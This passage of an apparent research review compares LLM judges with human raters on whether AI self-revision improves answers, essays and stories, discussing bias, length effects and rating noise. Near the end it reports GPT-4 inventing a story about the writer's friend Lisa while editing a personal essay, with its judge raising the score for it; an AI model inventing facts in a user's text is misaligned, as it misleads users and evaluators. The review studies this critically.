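| Both | 126 | 85.3 | 91.3 | 76 |

Bell and colleagues take the difference between 85.3% and 91.3% as a sign that the judge may be slightly biased. All of that difference comes from the comparison with prompted revision, where the judge and the majority agreed on only 56% of pairs. Two judges who favoured the trained models 74% and 86% of the time, choosing independently and without ties, would agree on about 67%. With 61 pairs, the margin of error on the 56% is about 12 points. The result is therefore no evidence that Opus could tell which of two revised answers people would prefer, even though Opus and the majority both favoured the trained models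 overall.

Majority votes also make people's preferences look stronger than they are. If each rater independently prefers the trained model's answer 75% of the time, a majority of three will prefer it 84% of the time. When Bell and colleagues counted every rater's vote separately, the trained models won 66% to 76% of the votes, depending on the subject. When Opus judged the same comparisons, the trained models won 86% to 94% of the time. Raters also disagreed with one another, most often in finance.

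The main results exclude a fourth subject, law, because the judge's verdicts there depended heavily on how many principles it received. Qwen's win rate over plain answers was 16% with 12 legal principles and 49% with the full set of 53. On the 32 legal pairs that people rated, the majority favoured the trained model 84% of the time, while Opus favoured it 64% of the time. Adding these pairs to the others would bring the overall win rates to 85% for people and 86% for Opus, because errors in opposite directions would nearly cancel out.

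### Length in the trained models' answers

The trained models' final answers averaged 568 tokens, compared with 284 for prompted revision and 238 for plain answers. The paper is inconsistent about which model's answers people rated, naming Olmo 3 7B in one place and Tulu 3 8B in another. For both models, the trained version's answers were about 63% longer than the prompted revisions.

To check for length bias, Bell and colleagues looked at pairs in which both methods had revised the answer and the trained model's answer was the same length or shorter. The table gives Opus's win rates for the trained model over prompted revision on general principles.

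| Model | All pairs, % | Both revised, % | Both revised, trained answer no longer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8 | 55.0 | 45.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0 | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9 | 82.9 | 75.8 |

The preference largely held for Mistral and Tulu, but not for Olmo. Olmo has only 62 pairs in the last column, so its true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 57%. The two larger models produced too few short answers to test. Bell and colleagues applied this filter only to the judge's verdicts, so length may also explain part of the human preference, particularly if the raters read Olmo's answers.

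Bell and colleagues' earlier work on Reflect compared the judge with people less directly, because people rated single answers rather than choosing between a draft and its revision. On a five-point scale, the judge's ratings differed from people's by an average of 1.03 points for one set of principles and 0.71 for the other. People differed from one another by about as much (0.94 and 1.09). Most of the average gains that Bell and colleagues reported for Reflect were smaller than these differences. The judge may still measure such gains accurately over hundreds of answers, but the comparison doesn't show that a reader would notice them.

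### Blind comparisons of drafts and revisions

The most direct test is in *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), where Gemma 3 27B wrote stories based on Persian proverbs and then corrected them itself. In a blind comparison of 40 pairs of initial and refined stories, people preferred the refined version in 65%. This is similar to the 59% win rate that unaided revisions of Reddit summaries received from human evaluators in the 2023 language-feedback experiment. The margin of error is about 15 points because the sample is small, so the result barely rules out an even split. People's choices had no statistically significant correlation with the change in the LLM judge's scores.

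Professional writers provided stronger evidence in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), by Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B wrote paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction. Each model then edited its own paragraphs in two steps that resemble a critique and a revision:

1. The model marked phrases that needed work and assigned each to one of seven categories, such as cliché or purple prose.
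2. It rewrote each phrase with the help of 25 examples of professional edits in that category.

Twelve writers ranked the draft of each paragraph, the model's own edit and a professional writer's edit without knowing which was which. On average, the draft ranked 2.55, the model's edit 1.99 and the professional's edit 1.47, where 1 is best.

These ranks also put limits on how often the model's edit beat the draft. A version's rank is one plus the number of versions placed above it, so the draft's average rank of 2.55 means the two edited versions' win rates over it add up to 155%. The writer's edit can't have won more than 100% of the time, so the model's edit won at least 55% of the time. If the writer's edit beat the draft at least as often as the model's did, the model's edit won at most 78% of the time.

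Length bias probably doesn't explain this preference. About 65% of the model's edits replaced text, 25% deleted it and only 10% inserted it, and raters were told to ignore length. In one paragraph, a character's mind races, "her thoughts a tangled mess of worries and what-ifs", and the model shortened this to say only that her thoughts spiral. The examples of professional edits are an important qualification, because they gave the model guidance on style that an ordinary request to revise would not, though they contained nothing about the particular draft.

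The researchers also tested whether the model needed help finding the faults. In half of the comparisons, a professional writer marked the phrases and the model only rewrote them. These edits also had an average rank of 1.99. For this kind of writing, the model seems to be limited by how well it rewrites rather than how well it finds problems. The pattern on mathematics and exam questions is the opposite. The models were good at simplifying overwrought prose but mostly failed to supply missing detail.

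In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), most of the gain from editing came from choosing the best of many attempts. The researchers trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on professional edits and had them edit 100 drafts, with 20 attempts at each. A reward model, also trained on professional edits, scored the attempts, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly picked remaining edit and the highest-scoring edit. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, with 1 the best. The randomly picked edit was thus only slightly better than the draft, even after training and the removal of low-scoring attempts.

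The same work shows that an LLM judge can miss an improvement that people see. The researchers tested judges on pairs built from the earlier study's drafts and edits. GPT-4o agreed with the professional writers on 38% of the pairs and o3 on 41%, although guessing would give 50%. The specially trained reward model agreed on 73%. Some of the pairs involved edits by human writers, so a preference for machine-written prose probably contributed to the judges' low scores. These judges are now old. They tended to prefer the versions that the professional writers liked less, whereas the judge of the college essays overrated the edited text.

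### Revisions guided by experts

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, also from November 2026, finance professionals compared three chat models' answers to questions about public companies, chose the best and wrote comments. A language model then revised the answers in two ways, once using a summary of the experts' comments and once using only their votes. With only the votes, the model had to infer why the winning answer was better than the other two.

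For 50 questions, another 100 finance professionals rated the best original answer and its two revisions without knowing which was which. The original averaged 6.87 out of 10, the revision based on comments 7.33 and the revision based on votes 7.29. Both gains were statistically significant, but only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the ratings. The gain from comments was larger when the question was relevant to the rater's work (0.53 points) than when it wasn't (0.29).

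The two revised versions did about equally well, so the written comments seem to have added little on average. But the model that used only votes could also borrow material from the two losing answers, which a self-revising model doesn't have. The researchers didn't include a revision without expert input, so their results can't show how much of the gain depended on the experts.

The ratings also varied a lot across questions and raters. The original had the highest average rating on 18 of the 50 questions, and on 28 questions the raters were largely split over which version was best. Revision clearly helped on one question, about T-Mobile's average profit margin over five years, where the original averaged 5.7 and the revision based on comments averaged 8.3. One rater liked that the revision explained what had driven this particular company's margin changes.

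Weak originals gained up to 4 points after revision, while the strongest, rated 9 or 10, lost 2.2 on average. The correlation between an original's rating and its gain was −0.90. Part of this correlation would appear even if revision had no effect, because an original that got a high rating by luck tends to be rated lower the second time. If the ratings of the two versions were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation would still be −0.71. The pattern nevertheless fits the evidence from answer keys that revision helps less when the draft is already good.

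### Why people agreed with one judge more than the other

The essay study and the Reflect-Reasoning study differ in so many ways that a direct comparison can't isolate the cause. The last column shows which differences the researchers tested with human ratings.

| Difference | Pan and colleagues | Bell and colleagues | Tested with human ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The editing model, with the dialogue in view | A separate model | Partly: without the dialogue, GPT-3.5 stayed close to people |
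| Rounds | Five | One | Partly: most human-rated gains stopped after the first |
| Model | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Five open models | Partly: GPT-4 diverged less than GPT-3.5 |
| Training to revise | None | Yes | No |
| Question to raters | How good is the essay? | Which answer follows the principles better? | No |
| Rating method | A score for one essay | A choice between two answers | No |
| Original text | Written by people | Written by a model | No |

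The evidence is strongest for the judge's role in the editing, because Pan and colleagues varied that role while keeping the model and essays the same. Their result also suggests that a judge can match people's average scores without coming from another model family.

What raters are asked probably matters as well. Bell and colleagues asked about principles, which is closer to asking how well a text follows instructions, while Pan and colleagues asked about the quality of personal essays. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human reviewers on 30 pairs of texts. The judge agreed with the reviewers on 63% of pairs about which text followed the instructions better, but on only 40% about which was better written. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge's scores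 for stories differed significantly from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity, and the judge strongly preferred stories written by language models. Neither of these two experiments involved revision, so they support this explanation only indirectly.

Some of the agreement between people and Opus in Bell and colleagues' study also came from an easy comparison, in which both nearly always preferred the trained model's answers to plain ones. Most single revisions are probably closer to their drafts than those two sets of answers were to each other.

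### What human ratings can't settle

Raters can disagree without being careless, because two skilled readers can want different things from a paragraph. The professional writers in the 2024 study had an agreement score of 0.505 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A majority vote doesn't show this disagreement. A revision that 60% of readers prefer can win the vote, and so can one that every reader finds slightly better, but the two are quite different for a user.

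People can also favour longer answers, as they did in the Reddit experiment. The revision prompts in the finance study reduced this risk with an instruction to stay within 20% of the original length, but the model didn't always comply. One revision cut an answer from 1,643 words to 478 by removing irrelevant material.

Factual errors are harder for raters to catch. The finance professionals took a median of 21 minutes to rate 15 answers, less than a minute and a half each, which left no time to check figures. The researchers had also prompted the model to draw on its own knowledge of the field, and they warn that revision may introduce invented facts. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two experienced annotators compared original and revised answers on a wide range of subjects and said they couldn't rule out that the revisions had introduced new faults.

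In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 edited a personal essay about happiness and added a story about the writer's best friend Lisa, a successful lawyer. The model had no information about the writer's friends. Its judge praised the story as a real-world example and raised the depth score from 9 to 10. Human raters saw only one version of the essay, so they could not tell that GPT-4 had invented the story.

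Researchers can ask people about accuracy separately. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), one annotator marked 960 answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect without knowing which were drafts and which were revisions. The annotator was unsure about only 14. The researchers could then match each draft with its revision and count recoveries (wrong answers made correct) and harmful flips (correct answers made wrong). Checking essays and long reports would take much more work, because someone would have to check each claim in both versions.
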